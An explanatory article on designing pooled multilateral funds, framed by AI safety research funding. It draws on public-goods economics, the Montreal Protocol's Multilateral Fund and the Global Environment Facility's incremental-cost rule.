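# Design of pooled multilateral funds for AI safety research and evaluation

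## Pooled funds, public goods and the difference between global and local benefits

A pooled multilateral fund takes money from several governments, and sometimes from companies and foundations, and spends it under common rules on something that benefits many countries. Governments have set up such funds to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, pay for crop research and prepare poorer countries for pandemics. Pooled funds for artificial intelligence (AI) safety research and for testing AI models are newer. A few exist, and others are still proposals. How such a fund should work depends on what it pays for and who benefits, and most of the terms used to discuss these questions come from the economics of public goods.

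### The parts of a fund

Most large pooled funds divide the work among separate bodies. The World Bank's *Understanding Financial Intermediary Funds* (2024) describes the usual arrangement. Contributors, mostly governments, provide grants. A governing board sets priorities, selects the implementing bodies and approves spending. Contributor and recipient governments typically decide who sits on the board, and civil society organisations sometimes have a place. A trustee receives the money, invests it until it is needed, and pays it out on the board's instructions. A secretariat supports the board and handles daily administration. The implementing bodies, typically development banks and UN agencies, draw up projects with recipient countries and submit them to the board. They then disburse the money they receive and supervise the work under their own procedures.

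This separation keeps the institution that holds the money away from the choice of projects, at least on paper. In 2024 the World Bank was trustee of 26 such funds, hosted the secretariats of 18 and acted as an implementing body for 20. It had no decision-making authority in any of them. An institution that holds the money, houses the staff and also applies for grants has an obvious conflict of interest. The Bank responds that different units perform the three roles. The World Bank Group received 10 per cent of what the funds paid to implementing bodies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, which gives little sign of abuse.

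Money reaches a fund in stages, so a government may announce a large sum before committing to pay it. The glossary of the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* defines a pledge as a donor's expression of interest. The pledge becomes a contribution when the donor signs an agreement with the trustee, though the donor's legislature may still have to approve the payment. Many funds collect pledges in a replenishment, a negotiation usually held every three to five years to refill the fund.

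The Pandemic Fund, which finances outbreak preparedness in low- and middle-income countries, illustrates these stages. By the end of June 2025, the World Bank, as trustee, had received $1,732 million and was waiting for another $940 million, of which $417 million was pledged without a signed agreement (World Bank, 2025). The board had by then approved $925 million: $826 million for projects, $59 million in fees for implementing bodies and $40 million for the secretariat and the trustee. Overheads were nearly 11 per cent of approvals. The fund had earned $169 million in investment income on its unspent balance since it began, more than enough to cover these overheads.

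### Why each country pays too little

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be prevented from using. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of star-gazing. One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from anyone else's, and if a town dims its lamps, everybody nearby sees better, including those who did not help. Because people can enjoy such a good without contributing to it, each has a reason to free-ride, which means leaving others to provide it.

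In a hypothetical example, two countries can pay for laboratories that warn both of new diseases. Each laboratory costs 10 and adds less benefit than the one before.

| Laboratory | Cost | Worth to each country | Worth to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Second | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 | 8 |

The two countries together should build three laboratories, because each costs 10 and the third is worth 14 to them, but the fourth only 8. A country that decides alone compares the cost with its own gain, so it will pay for only one. It then comes out 2 ahead and its neighbour 12 ahead, which gives both of them a reason to wait for the other to pay. If they built three and split the bill of 30, each would receive 28 for a payment of 15 and come out 13 ahead. This bargain is fragile, because once the neighbour has paid for two laboratories,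 the third would cost the other country 10 and be worth only 7 to it.

Within a country, the state solves this problem with taxes. There is no world government to tax countries, so Barrett concludes that an agreement between them must be one that each would rather keep than break. Two countries can often reach such an agreement. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes, each can credibly threaten to stop if the other does. The threat becomes less credible as the number of countries grows, because those that carry it out lose more of the benefit themselves. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, other countries went ahead without it.

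A country may hold back not only out of greed but also for fear that it will pay, others will not, and the good will never be provided. Assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed scale, reduce that fear, and Barrett credits them with keeping UN peacekeeping better supplied than voluntary contributions would. But they bind large payers only loosely. The United States negotiated its share of the UN's regular budget down from 25 to 22 per cent by withholding money. Governments that care about a good may still not want to pay for it through a common fund. In *Funding global public goods*, Bayer and Urpelainen (2013) argue that even environmentally aware donor countries have incentives to oppose multilateral climate finance.

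The results of frontier AI safety research and evaluation can also be public goods. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour and how well its safeguards hold, while alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Once a good test method is published, every developer and government can use it, and a safer model protects people in countries that paid nothing towards it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, observe that companies bear the costs of safety work but cannot capture all of its benefits, so they are likely to do too little. However, the work needs computing power and specialist staff, which are ordinary scarce goods, and intellectual property can keep results from others for a while.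 Some results are also dangerous to share. A technique for seeing how a model works inside may help people oversee it, but may equally help someone build a riskier one, and a full account of how a safeguard failed is useful to anyone who wants to defeat it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure for such material, so someone has to decide case by case how openly to share it.

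### Three ways in which efforts add up

The laboratories in the example simply add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not behave like this. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on stand for what each country puts in, and *X* for the amount of the good that everybody then enjoys. He distinguished three rules:

- Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. Everybody enjoys the total.
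- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Everybody enjoys only as much as the smallest contributor supplies.
- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Everybody enjoys what the largest contributor supplies, and the rest adds nothing.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* uses the plainer names aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. If three countries contribute 1, 4 and 7 units, the amount available is 12 under summation, 1 under the weakest link and 7 under the best shot. One more unit from the country contributing 4 raises the amount under summation to 13 but doesn't change the other two. A fund that gave its money to that country would therefore help only under summation.

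Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is smaller under the weakest link than under summation, because every country knows that its own lapse lowers the level for everyone. The shortfall is larger under the best shot, because all but one country can leave the effort to another. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction on people who contributed in sequence, and found the least free-riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot. The subjects were not governments, however, and the history of real funds is less clear-cut.

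**Summation.** Cutting greenhouse gases is the standard example, because a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Countries make some cuts unprompted, because the first ones cost almost nothing, but then they do too little. They may cut less when others cut more, and polluting industry can move to countries that have not acted. How much this matters depends on how far the benefits exceed the costs. Barrett cites a 1988 US government estimate that the United States would gain benefits worth 65 times the cost if it alone implemented the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, and 170 times if other countries joined. For a modest policy on greenhouse gases, he cites an estimated worldwide ratio of about 3 to 1, which leaves much less gain with which to persuade reluctant countries. A fund for this kind of good needs wide membership, shares that contributors settle in advance,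 and a steady supply of money. Pierre Jacquet and Sarah Marniesse, in another chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, single out predictable finance as the requirement for goods that countries supply bit by bit.

**Weakest link.** No country could safely stop vaccinating against smallpox while the disease survived anywhere. Rich countries had already eliminated it at home, so additional money was most useful in the poorest country where people still caught it. A weakest-link fund therefore sends its money to the countries with the least capacity, whether or not they contributed. Smallpox eradication was also an exceptionally good investment. On the figures Barrett reports, it was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world, including $350 million to industrial countries that would no longer need to vaccinate, and it took $98 million of international assistance.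 He puts the ratio of benefits to costs at 459 to 1, counting only that assistance. The poor countries bore two-thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their borders, and including their spending lowers the ratio to roughly 150 to 1.

Yet the campaign nearly failed for lack of money. World Health Organization members were required to pay about a third of the outside funding under its scale of assessments. The rest depended on bilateral aid and donations, and donations came in slowly even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett attributes this to governments not understanding how much they stood to gain. Hirshleifer's result that weakest-link goods suffer less from free-riding therefore does not guarantee that anyone will pay for the weakest link.

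A **best-shot** good needs to be produced only once, as one effective polio vaccine is enough for the whole world. Hirshleifer and Barrett seem to disagree about such goods, since Hirshleifer found that they had the worst shortfall and Barrett counts some of them among the easiest to supply. The difference lies in how much the country that values the good most would gain. If its benefit is greater than the cost of the good, that country has enough reason to pay for all of it. Polio vaccine met this condition. The March of Dimes, a private American foundation, paid for the research with American children in mind, and the world uses the result. If no country's benefit covers the cost, but the benefits to all countries together do, nobody will act alone and a common fund can pay for the good. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is funded this way. Research on tropical diseases has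 long lacked such an arrangement. In 2000, by an estimate that Barrett quotes, 10 per cent of global research funds went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that affects the poorest. Even when several states could each afford a good and profit from it, their leaders would rather that another country paid, as a review of *Why Cooperate?* notes of satellite navigation.

A best-shot fund should concentrate its money on the few teams most likely to succeed, wherever they work. Having many contributors helps to share the cost, but the fund does not need many recipients. Jacquet and Marniesse add that the money should come quickly and in large amounts, because they assume that more research makes a discovery more likely. A board may still sensibly back several rival teams. With a vaccine, for example, nobody knows beforehand which attempt will work.

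Many problems involve more than one of these rules. In Jacquet and Marniesse's account, fighting HIV/AIDS requires a vaccine that somebody has to discover once and health systems that every affected country has to run year after year. A fund that covers both will need to choose recipients differently for each.

### Where the benefits fall and where the money goes

Arguments about funds often confuse which countries gain from a project with where the fund spends its money. A grant to a laboratory in Boston for a malaria vaccine is spent in the United States, but most of the people it helps live elsewhere. A grant for a rural clinic may go largely to a foreign building firm, although only the neighbourhood gains from the clinic. The UN pays countries standard rates for the peacekeeping troops they send, and Barrett notes that for some countries these rates exceed the cost of deployment, which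 helps to explain why Pakistan sends so many troops to keep the peace in other countries.

A fund can set separate rules for who benefits from a project and who receives the money. A benefit condition specifies who must gain from a project for it to qualify. It may require a global benefit, which reaches countries other than the one where the project takes place, or a local benefit, which stays there. A return rule requires that a contributor's payments come back to its own laboratories and firms. European research funds have the longest experience with return rules. A fund can have either rule, both or neither. A project can benefit other countries even if a rich country's scientists hold the grant. According to an estimate that Barrett cites, research spending in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in a year, almost half of all official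 development assistance at the time.

Global and local benefits also tend to come from the same project. Economists, following Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, use the term "joint products" when one activity yields both a gain that the provider keeps and another that everybody shares. A disease laboratory, for example, tests local samples every week and may one day give the world early warning. The local gain makes free-riding less of a problem because the host has its own reason to build. Jacquet and Marniesse describe firms in sub-Saharan Africa that treat employees with AIDS because the illness is costly to the employer, and so contribute to controlling the epidemic. Joint products help a fund because the host will pay for part of the project itself, but the board has to work out how large that part is.

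### Incremental cost, worked through

The usual answer is to pay only the incremental cost, which is the difference between the cost of a project that also yields global benefits and the cost of what the country would have done for itself. In a hypothetical case, a host country plans an ordinary project that benefits no one abroad, but it could instead build a costlier alternative that does.

| | Ordinary project | Alternative |
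|---|---|---|
| Cost | 60 | 100 |
| Worth to the host | 70 | 75 |
| Worth to other countries | 0 | 60 |
| Host's net gain without a grant | 10 | −25 |
| Net gain to all countries | 10 | 35 |

Without a grant, the host builds the ordinary project, even though the alternative is better by 25 for the world as a whole. The alternative costs 40 more but is worth only 5 more to the host, so the host needs a grant of 35 to be no worse off. With that grant, it spends 65 of its own money, receives benefits worth 75 and keeps its net gain of 10. The other countries pay the 35 and receive benefits worth 60.

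How the board decides depends on the rule it works under:

- Under a **global-only rule** it counts nothing but the gain to other countries. It sets 60 against a cost of 100 and refuses the alternative, although all countries together would get 135 for that 100. A stricter version, which bars any project from which the host itself profits, leads to the same refusal. A loose version, under which any global benefit at all qualifies a project for full funding, has the opposite fault: the fund pays 100, which is 65 more than the host needed.
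- Under a **local-only rule** it counts nothing but the gain to the host. The ordinary project comes out 10 ahead and the alternative 25 behind, so the board pays for the ordinary one. The host would have built that anyway. The grant frees 60 in its budget, and other countries receive nothing.
- Under an **incremental-cost rule** it pays 35, and the alternative goes ahead.

The grant must be at least 35, and any grant between 35 and 60 leaves neither side worse off than before. A board that pays the full extra cost of 40 lets the host keep its additional benefit of 5. There is a practical case for paying the full extra cost, because a board can check prices with suppliers, whereas the host knows far better than any outsider what the project is worth to it and has an incentive to understate that value. If the host claims that the alternative is worth only 70 to it, no more than the ordinary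 project, the deduction disappears and the grant rises to 40. If it claims 60, the grant rises to 50. The host can also understate the cost of the ordinary project, giving it as 50 and so adding another 10 to the apparent extra cost. This is another form of free-riding, in which a recipient country hides what a good is worth to it in the hope that others will pay.

Now suppose that the extra local benefit is 45 instead of 5, so the alternative is worth 115 to the host. The extra cost is still 40, but the host now gains 15 from the alternative and only 10 from the ordinary project, so it will choose the alternative unaided and should not receive a grant. Other countries still receive their 60, and a payment from the fund would not increase it. The host might have trouble raising 100 at the outset, but a loan would meet that need. It might also report a value of 75, conceal the other 40, and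 collect a grant of 35 for something it was going to do anyway.

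## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and, more recently, gases that warm the climate. It has applied the incremental-cost rule to individual factories since the early 1990s. Recipient countries have as many votes as donor countries.

### Bringing China and India into the treaty

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet radiation. At the time, rich countries made and used most of these chemicals, but demand for refrigerators was growing quickly in China and India. If those two countries had stayed outside the treaty, their factories could eventually have undone much of other countries' progress. Both made financial help a condition of joining.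 Rich countries had a strong reason to pay, because wider membership would raise the already large return on their own controls, as Barrett's figures for the United States show.

Negotiators disagreed about whether the fund should be financed with new money. According to United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) records, one delegation in the 1990 talks wanted to place the scheme in the World Bank and pay for it from the Bank's existing resources. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) proposed instead that contributions be additional to other aid, and the parties (the countries that had joined the treaty) adopted this principle when they met in London that June. They created an interim fund for 1991 to 1993 and then made it permanent. They did so without a firm estimate of the total cost, since Brazil, China, Egypt and India had produced only preliminary studies of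 what compliance would cost them.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the treaty text, commits the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries that comply with the controls. The word "agreed" protects contributors, because a country can't claim whatever amount it chooses. Disputes are then about which costs count, so someone has to be responsible for deciding.

### Who pays and who votes

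Only developed countries owe contributions. Their shares follow the United Nations scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income. The parties set the total every three years, after the expert Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimates what developing countries will need.

A contributor keeps some control over where its money goes. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Multilateral Fund*, it may count its own bilateral projects as up to 20 per cent of its contribution. A government that owes $10 million can therefore direct $2 million itself, though only to costs that the fund would accept anyway. Under the same terms, the fund cannot commit money before receiving it. This prevents it from promising a factory money that a legislature later refuses to pay, but late payments delay projects.

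The Executive Committee, which approves the spending, has 14 members, seven from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If it can't reach consensus, the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* require a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. With all 14 members voting, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group, so any four members of either group can block it. The full meeting of the parties uses the same majority rule when it votes on the fund.

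In 2025 Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden and the United States held the seven seats for developed countries. Argentina, Bahrain, China, Cuba, Kyrgyzstan, Lesotho and Togo held the seven for developing countries, so Lesotho had the same vote as Japan. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a 1999 case study, calls this equality "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". At the World Bank, by contrast, votes depend largely on how much capital a country has subscribed. The interim fund also divided its seats equally, which suggests that developing countries won equal representation as part of the original bargain.

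UNEP, the World Bank, the United Nations Development Programme and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) carry out most of the work. Under the terms of reference, the committee must assess any project above $500,000. For smaller projects, a country that disagrees with a funding decision can ask the committee to review it.

### Costing a factory conversion

The fund's newest cost guidelines cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used mainly in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and the parties brought them under the treaty in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. The fund's Executive Committee began work on the guidelines in 2017 and agreed on them in December 2024 (Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund, 2025).

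To qualify for a grant, a company must first show that its factory's production capacity existed by a cut-off date, which is 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 1 January 2024 for a second group with a later timetable. Without a cut-off, a company could install equipment for the old gas and then collect a grant to replace it.

The agency handling the project then adds up the costs of changing over. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes patents and royalties, new equipment, retraining and the research that adapts a technology to local conditions. Higher running costs count too, but only for a transition period. The project must use the most cost-effective option, and no item may be counted twice. Under the list, savings are judged case by case, which gives a company some reason to understate them.

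The total then cannot exceed a ceiling based on how many kilograms of HFCs the factory uses in a year. Within that ceiling, the committee also sets an allowance for higher running costs.

| Product | Ceiling on the grant ($ per kg) | Allowance for running costs ($ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigerators | 13.76 | 5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 16.50 | 5.50 |
| Residential air conditioning | 13.60 | 7.60 |
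| Commercial air conditioning | 15.00 | 7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | 9.00 | 5.20 |

Finally, by long-standing practice, the committee reduces the grant if a company from a developed country owns part of the factory, or if the factory exports much of its output to developed countries. A foreign parent can pay its share of the conversion, and customers in rich countries can cover some of the cost through higher prices. The fund's money is supposed to help developing countries comply, but a grant to a multinational's subsidiary may do little more than raise its profits.

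A hypothetical refrigerator factory uses 50,000 kg of HFCs a year, and a foreign company owns a quarter of it. The committee deducts a quarter for the foreign ownership and a further tenth for exports.

| Step | Amount ($) |
|---|---|
| Equipment, licences and training | 520,000 |
| Dearer components during the transition | +350,000 |
| Savings on cheaper refrigerant | −90,000 |
| Incremental cost | 780,000 |
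| Ceiling: 50,000 kg × $13.76 | 688,000 |
| After removing the foreign quarter | 516,000 |
| After removing a tenth for exports | 464,400 |

The net running cost is $260,000, or $5.20 per kg, which is within the allowance. The fund pays $464,400, a little over $9 per kg, and the owners pay the remaining $315,600. Hiding its savings on refrigerant would not have increased the company's grant, because the ceiling already limited it. A fixed ceiling per kilogram therefore protects the fund against some of the exaggeration that makes incremental cost hard to measure, but it also penalises factories whose conversion costs are genuinely high.

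Small firms get a higher funding ceiling because they spread the cost of equipment over fewer products. A firm that makes commercial refrigerators and uses 10,000 kg a year can receive 32 per cent more per kilogram, up to a total of $217,800. Firms partly owned by a multinational do not qualify for the extra funding.

Some of the largest grants were for closing chemical plants. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million to end its production of CFCs, and in 2013 it agreed to pay up to $385 million to end production of their first replacements, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), by 2030. Grants for closing plants are calculated differently from grants to refrigerator factories. For plants that make HFCs, the guidelines allow grants to cover lost profits, compensation for displaced workers and the cost of dismantling the site.

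For countries that only service equipment, the committee largely replaces the calculation with a fixed schedule. A country that uses 100 tonnes of HFCs a year for servicing can receive $170,000 to cut its use by 10 per cent, or about $17 per kilogram. One that uses 10 tonnes can receive $135,000, or about $135 per kilogram. Most larger countries get no more than $5.10 per kilogram. Small countries receive more per kilogram because they must train technicians and customs officers however little gas they use. The schedule also avoids long negotiations over small sums.

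Costing each conversion separately does not guarantee that the fund will choose a lasting solution. Some factories replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to the ozone layer, then replaced those with HFCs, and now have to convert again. Under its guidelines, the fund can pay for second and third conversions, including some that replace technology it financed earlier. Refusing would penalise companies that complied early with the technology then available. Still, converting the same factory has to be paid for several times because each round of controls dealt with only part of the damage.

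### Energy efficiency and the question of local benefits

The early grants paid for a benefit that was almost entirely global, since a refrigerator without CFCs keeps food no colder than one with them. Energy efficiency also saves the owner money. Suppose a better air conditioner costs $40 more to make and uses $20 less electricity a year. The owner recovers the extra cost in two years, and everyone benefits from lower power station emissions. On a strict reading of incremental cost, the fund should pay nothing, because the electricity savings cover the extra cost.

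The factory pays the $40, but its customers collect the savings. If buyers look only at the price in the shop, the factory has little reason to build the better model. A factory that is already replacing its production line for a new gas can also improve the design more cheaply than it could later. These are good reasons to help, though not necessarily with a grant. A fund that pays for efficiency has less money left to help countries meet legally binding controls, and other institutions already finance efficiency.

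When the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, they asked the committee for guidance on the cost of "maintaining and/or enhancing" energy efficiency. Paying to maintain efficiency is easier to justify, because a replacement that used more electricity than the old model would itself harm the climate, while paying to enhance it goes beyond what the treaty requires. In June 2018 the committee deferred its HFC cost guidelines while the parties discussed efficiency (Multilateral Fund, *Decision 81/67*, 2018). It later moved efficiency into separate talks, which were still going on in 2025.

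The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) describes projects that will use revolving funds for energy efficiency alongside grants for compliance. A revolving fund makes loans and uses the repayments to make new ones. A company that saves on electricity can repay its loan from those savings.

This area still receives grants, however. According to a UNIDO release carried by Zawya, *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, the July 2026 approvals included a pilot that combines an HFC conversion with energy efficiency improvements at the refrigeration plant of a leading shrimp exporter in Ecuador. UNIDO counts around 75 similar plants that could copy it. If the pilot cuts electricity bills as intended, the exporter will keep a good part of the benefit, so the case for using public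 money depends on what the operators of the other plants learn from it.

### Results and the replenishment for 2027–2029

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the ozone layer is recovering. The advocacy institute IGSD (2023) reports that the fund had paid out about $3.6 billion in 144 countries by 2023. It puts the cost at $0.07 for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent of emissions the fund prevented. That cost is very low, but it depends on how much of the reduction one credits to the fund, and IGSD was arguing for a larger budget for the fund.

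The newer work on HFCs has produced fewer results so far. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the fund had approved at least 91 first-stage national plans by November 2026, and that UNEP's deputy head credited these investments with helping to avoid more than 78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Individual projects are often small. UNIDO's 43 approvals that July totaled $14 million, an average of about $326,000.

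The parties agreed on a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. TEAP estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029. Meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties settled on $695 million. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier contributions. The total is 28 per cent below the previous one and little more than half of TEAP's lower estimate. It is also smaller in real terms than the 1994 figure of $455 million, which IGSD valued at close to $1 billion in 2023 dollars.

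The Ozone Secretariat described the package as adequate, but many delegates said it did not reflect the needs of the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The unspent money probably weakened their case, because contributors can reasonably ask why they should pay more into a fund that has not used what it has. The Environmental Investigation Agency had already complained in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that underspending "does not represent prudence", and urged the committee to be more ambitious. TEAP estimates that the need will be $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030 to 2032, before it falls to between $600 million and $700 million. Contributors who pay less now may therefore face a larger bill at the next replenishment, unless countries convert more slowly or find the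 money themselves.

### Whether the money made the difference

The phase-out might have happened without the fund. The treaty bars its parties from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join risked losing both supplies and export markets. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes, and some users found that they could do without CFCs at little cost. If developing countries would have had to convert anyway, the fund only covered part of their costs.

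Trade restrictions mattered, but they were less of a threat to China and India, the two countries that other governments most wanted to include, because both could make CFCs themselves and had very large domestic markets. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the fund. This timing doesn't prove that the money persuaded them, but it fits what both had said they would do. The restrictions also became more powerful after they joined, because countries that stayed out had few significant trading partners left.

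The effect of each grant is harder to measure. UNIDO reports that companies in Brazil are also converting other production lines at their own expense. They may have learned from the grant that the new technology works, which would make the grant excellent value. They may equally have been ready to convert anyway, in which case the fund paid for conversions that would have happened without it. Outside assessors such as MOPAN, a network of 19 countries that examines the multilateral organisations they fund, can judge how well the fund operates (MOPAN, 2019), but they cannot observe what the same factories would have done without grants. The evidence that the fund brought countries into the treaty is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular price per kilogram.

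### CFC-11 and the limits of checking factories

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast after 2012 as before. Manufacturers once used the gas to make insulating foam, but countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The simplest explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for part of the slowdown, but the pattern pointed to new, undeclared production.

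In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They estimated that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, accounting for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency had found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

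China had used the fund's money to close its CFC plants, and the later illegal production does not show that those plants had reopened. Inspectors can confirm that a factory has dismantled its equipment, and national reports can show that licensed producers have stopped, but neither will reveal a new illegal plant in another province. The fund had paid for a permanent end to production but checked mainly the sites it knew about. Scientists measuring the air for research discovered the illegal production about six years after it began. They could locate the source only because there were monitoring stations downwind, which many industrial regions lack.

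A similar discrepancy has since appeared between atmospheric measurements of HFC-23 and the emissions that countries report. HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22 and traps more than 14,000 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over a century. The fund pays to have it destroyed. At Kigali in 2026, the parties asked their scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data, but did not require it.

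The Executive Committee agreed in July 2026 to pilot projects that would improve atmospheric monitoring. In November the full meeting discussed new stations in regions that lack them, particularly in the global South, but did not reach a decision. Possible host countries worried about their legal liability and about who would control the data, which could one day implicate their own factories.

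## The Global Environment Facility and the adaptation funds

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries, such as nature reserves and cleaner transport. Like the Multilateral Fund, it is supposed to cover only incremental costs. But its projects are rarely as easy to price as a factory conversion, and their global and local benefits are harder to separate. A forest reserve, for example, protects rare species for the world and clean water for nearby villages. The GEF has therefore had long arguments about which part of a project it should pay for. These arguments intensified when governments asked it to help people adapt to climate change, because most of the benefit of adaptation is local.

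### The clause on global benefits

Governments launched the GEF as a pilot in 1991 and restructured it in 1994. Its founding agreement, the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*, limits its funding to the "agreed incremental costs of measures to achieve agreed global environmental benefits". A project must therefore produce a global environmental benefit to qualify, and the grant may cover only the extra cost of producing that benefit. As in the ozone treaty, "agreed" leaves room for negotiation, here over the benefit as well as the cost. The money must also be "new and additional", a condition the ozone fund shares.

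In practice, a benefit counts as global if it serves one of the GEF's fields of work, such as biodiversity, climate change, shared rivers and seas, or long-lasting toxic chemicals. Most of these fields correspond to an international treaty. Cleaning up a village's polluted well would not qualify, even if the water was making people seriously ill, unless it also helped in one of these fields.

### Votes, trustee and country allocations

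The GEF's governing council has 32 seats: 16 for developing countries, 14 for developed countries and two for central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Many members represent a group of countries. In 2007 the Pacific island state of Kiribati shared a seat with 16 other countries, including Indonesia and the Philippines.

The council normally decides by consensus. If it votes, a proposal needs a double-weighted majority, meaning the support of members who represent at least 60 per cent of participating countries and at least 60 per cent of total contributions. With 186 participants, the first condition requires 112 countries, so 75 can block a proposal. Contributors that together have supplied more than 40 per cent of the money can also block one. Lesotho and Japan are equals in the ozone fund's committee. In this council they count equally towards the first condition, but Lesotho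 adds almost nothing to the second.

The council can approve projects over the objection of a single large contributor. Its decisions for 2007, published by GEF (2022), record that the United States member opposed four projects that June because of national legislation, but the council approved them.

The World Bank is the trustee. At each replenishment, the participants ask the Bank's executive directors to renew that authority, as in the draft resolution for the ninth replenishment (GEF, 2025).

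Since 2006 the GEF has also used a formula to divide much of its money among countries in advance. Under the guidelines of GEF (2006), each eligible country received either its own allocation for biodiversity and climate change or access to a share of a group's allocation. The formula gave every country a score:

Score = *B*⁰·⁸ × *P*

*B* is an index of the global benefits that a country could produce, based on factors such as its wildlife and greenhouse gas emissions. *P* is an index of performance, covering the country's policies, institutions and record with earlier projects. Doubling *P* doubles the score, while doubling *B* raises it by about 74 per cent. A revised version in 2010 added income per head, but gave it so little weight that halving a country's income raised its score by only 3 per cent. Later replenishments increased that weight. Minimum allocations protect small countries,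 which would otherwise receive very little because the formula favours large forests and high emissions.

### How staff applied the incremental-cost rule

In 2006 the GEF Evaluation Office examined how staff and countries were applying the rule. Its *Evaluation of Incremental Cost Assessment* (2007) checked 140 projects approved in 2005 against the reporting requirements and judged the technical quality of 86. The evaluators also interviewed 55 people, ran an online survey that 159 people began and 119 completed, and visited Kenya, Malaysia, Panama and Thailand.

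Every project document was supposed to cover six points in a separate section on incremental cost.

| Required point | Projects that included it | Strong or adequate quality |
|---|---|---|
| The country's goals and what it would do anyway | 75% | 63% |
| Global environmental objective | 36% | 80% |
| Alternative project | 78% | 48% |
| Scope of the analysis | 22% | 49% |
| Costs | 84% | 46% |
| How the parties reached agreement | 0% | 17% |

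The quality scores come from the smaller sample and also reflect material outside the required sections, so the global objective could be missing from most of those sections and still score best. The zero in the last row is more worrying, because negotiation was supposed to make the costs "agreed". About 90 per cent of the agency staff the evaluators interviewed did not know they had to report the negotiation.

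People also disagreed about what the rule was. Nearly half of the survey respondents saw incremental cost as a way of reasoning about a project, while just under a third saw it as a numerical calculation. A quarter felt they did not understand the term very well. The guidelines existed only in English, and staff reported that the concept translated poorly into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Swahili. Most people learned by copying earlier GEF-approved documents, including their mistakes. A programme to develop better methods had been inactive since 1999, and the GEF cancelled it in 2003 with about $1.1 million unspent.

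The calculation usually had little effect on the grant. Agency staff and the GEF secretariat agreed on a rough amount early, based on the money available, the country and how much partners might contribute. A consultant then calculated an incremental cost to match it. Approval also depended on raising enough money from partners, so staff had a reason to move items between the ordinary project and the partners' contribution until the ratio looked right. One long-serving agency official told the evaluators, "You wave your magic wand and decide." Countries also had an incentive to understate what they would have spent anyway.

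These practices also made the GEF's influence look larger than it was. On average, the incremental cost of a project was $13.3 million, of which the GEF paid $5.2 million and others paid $8.1 million, or about $1.60 for each GEF dollar. The usual claim of four dollars for each GEF dollar included spending on the ordinary project, for which the GEF could claim little credit.

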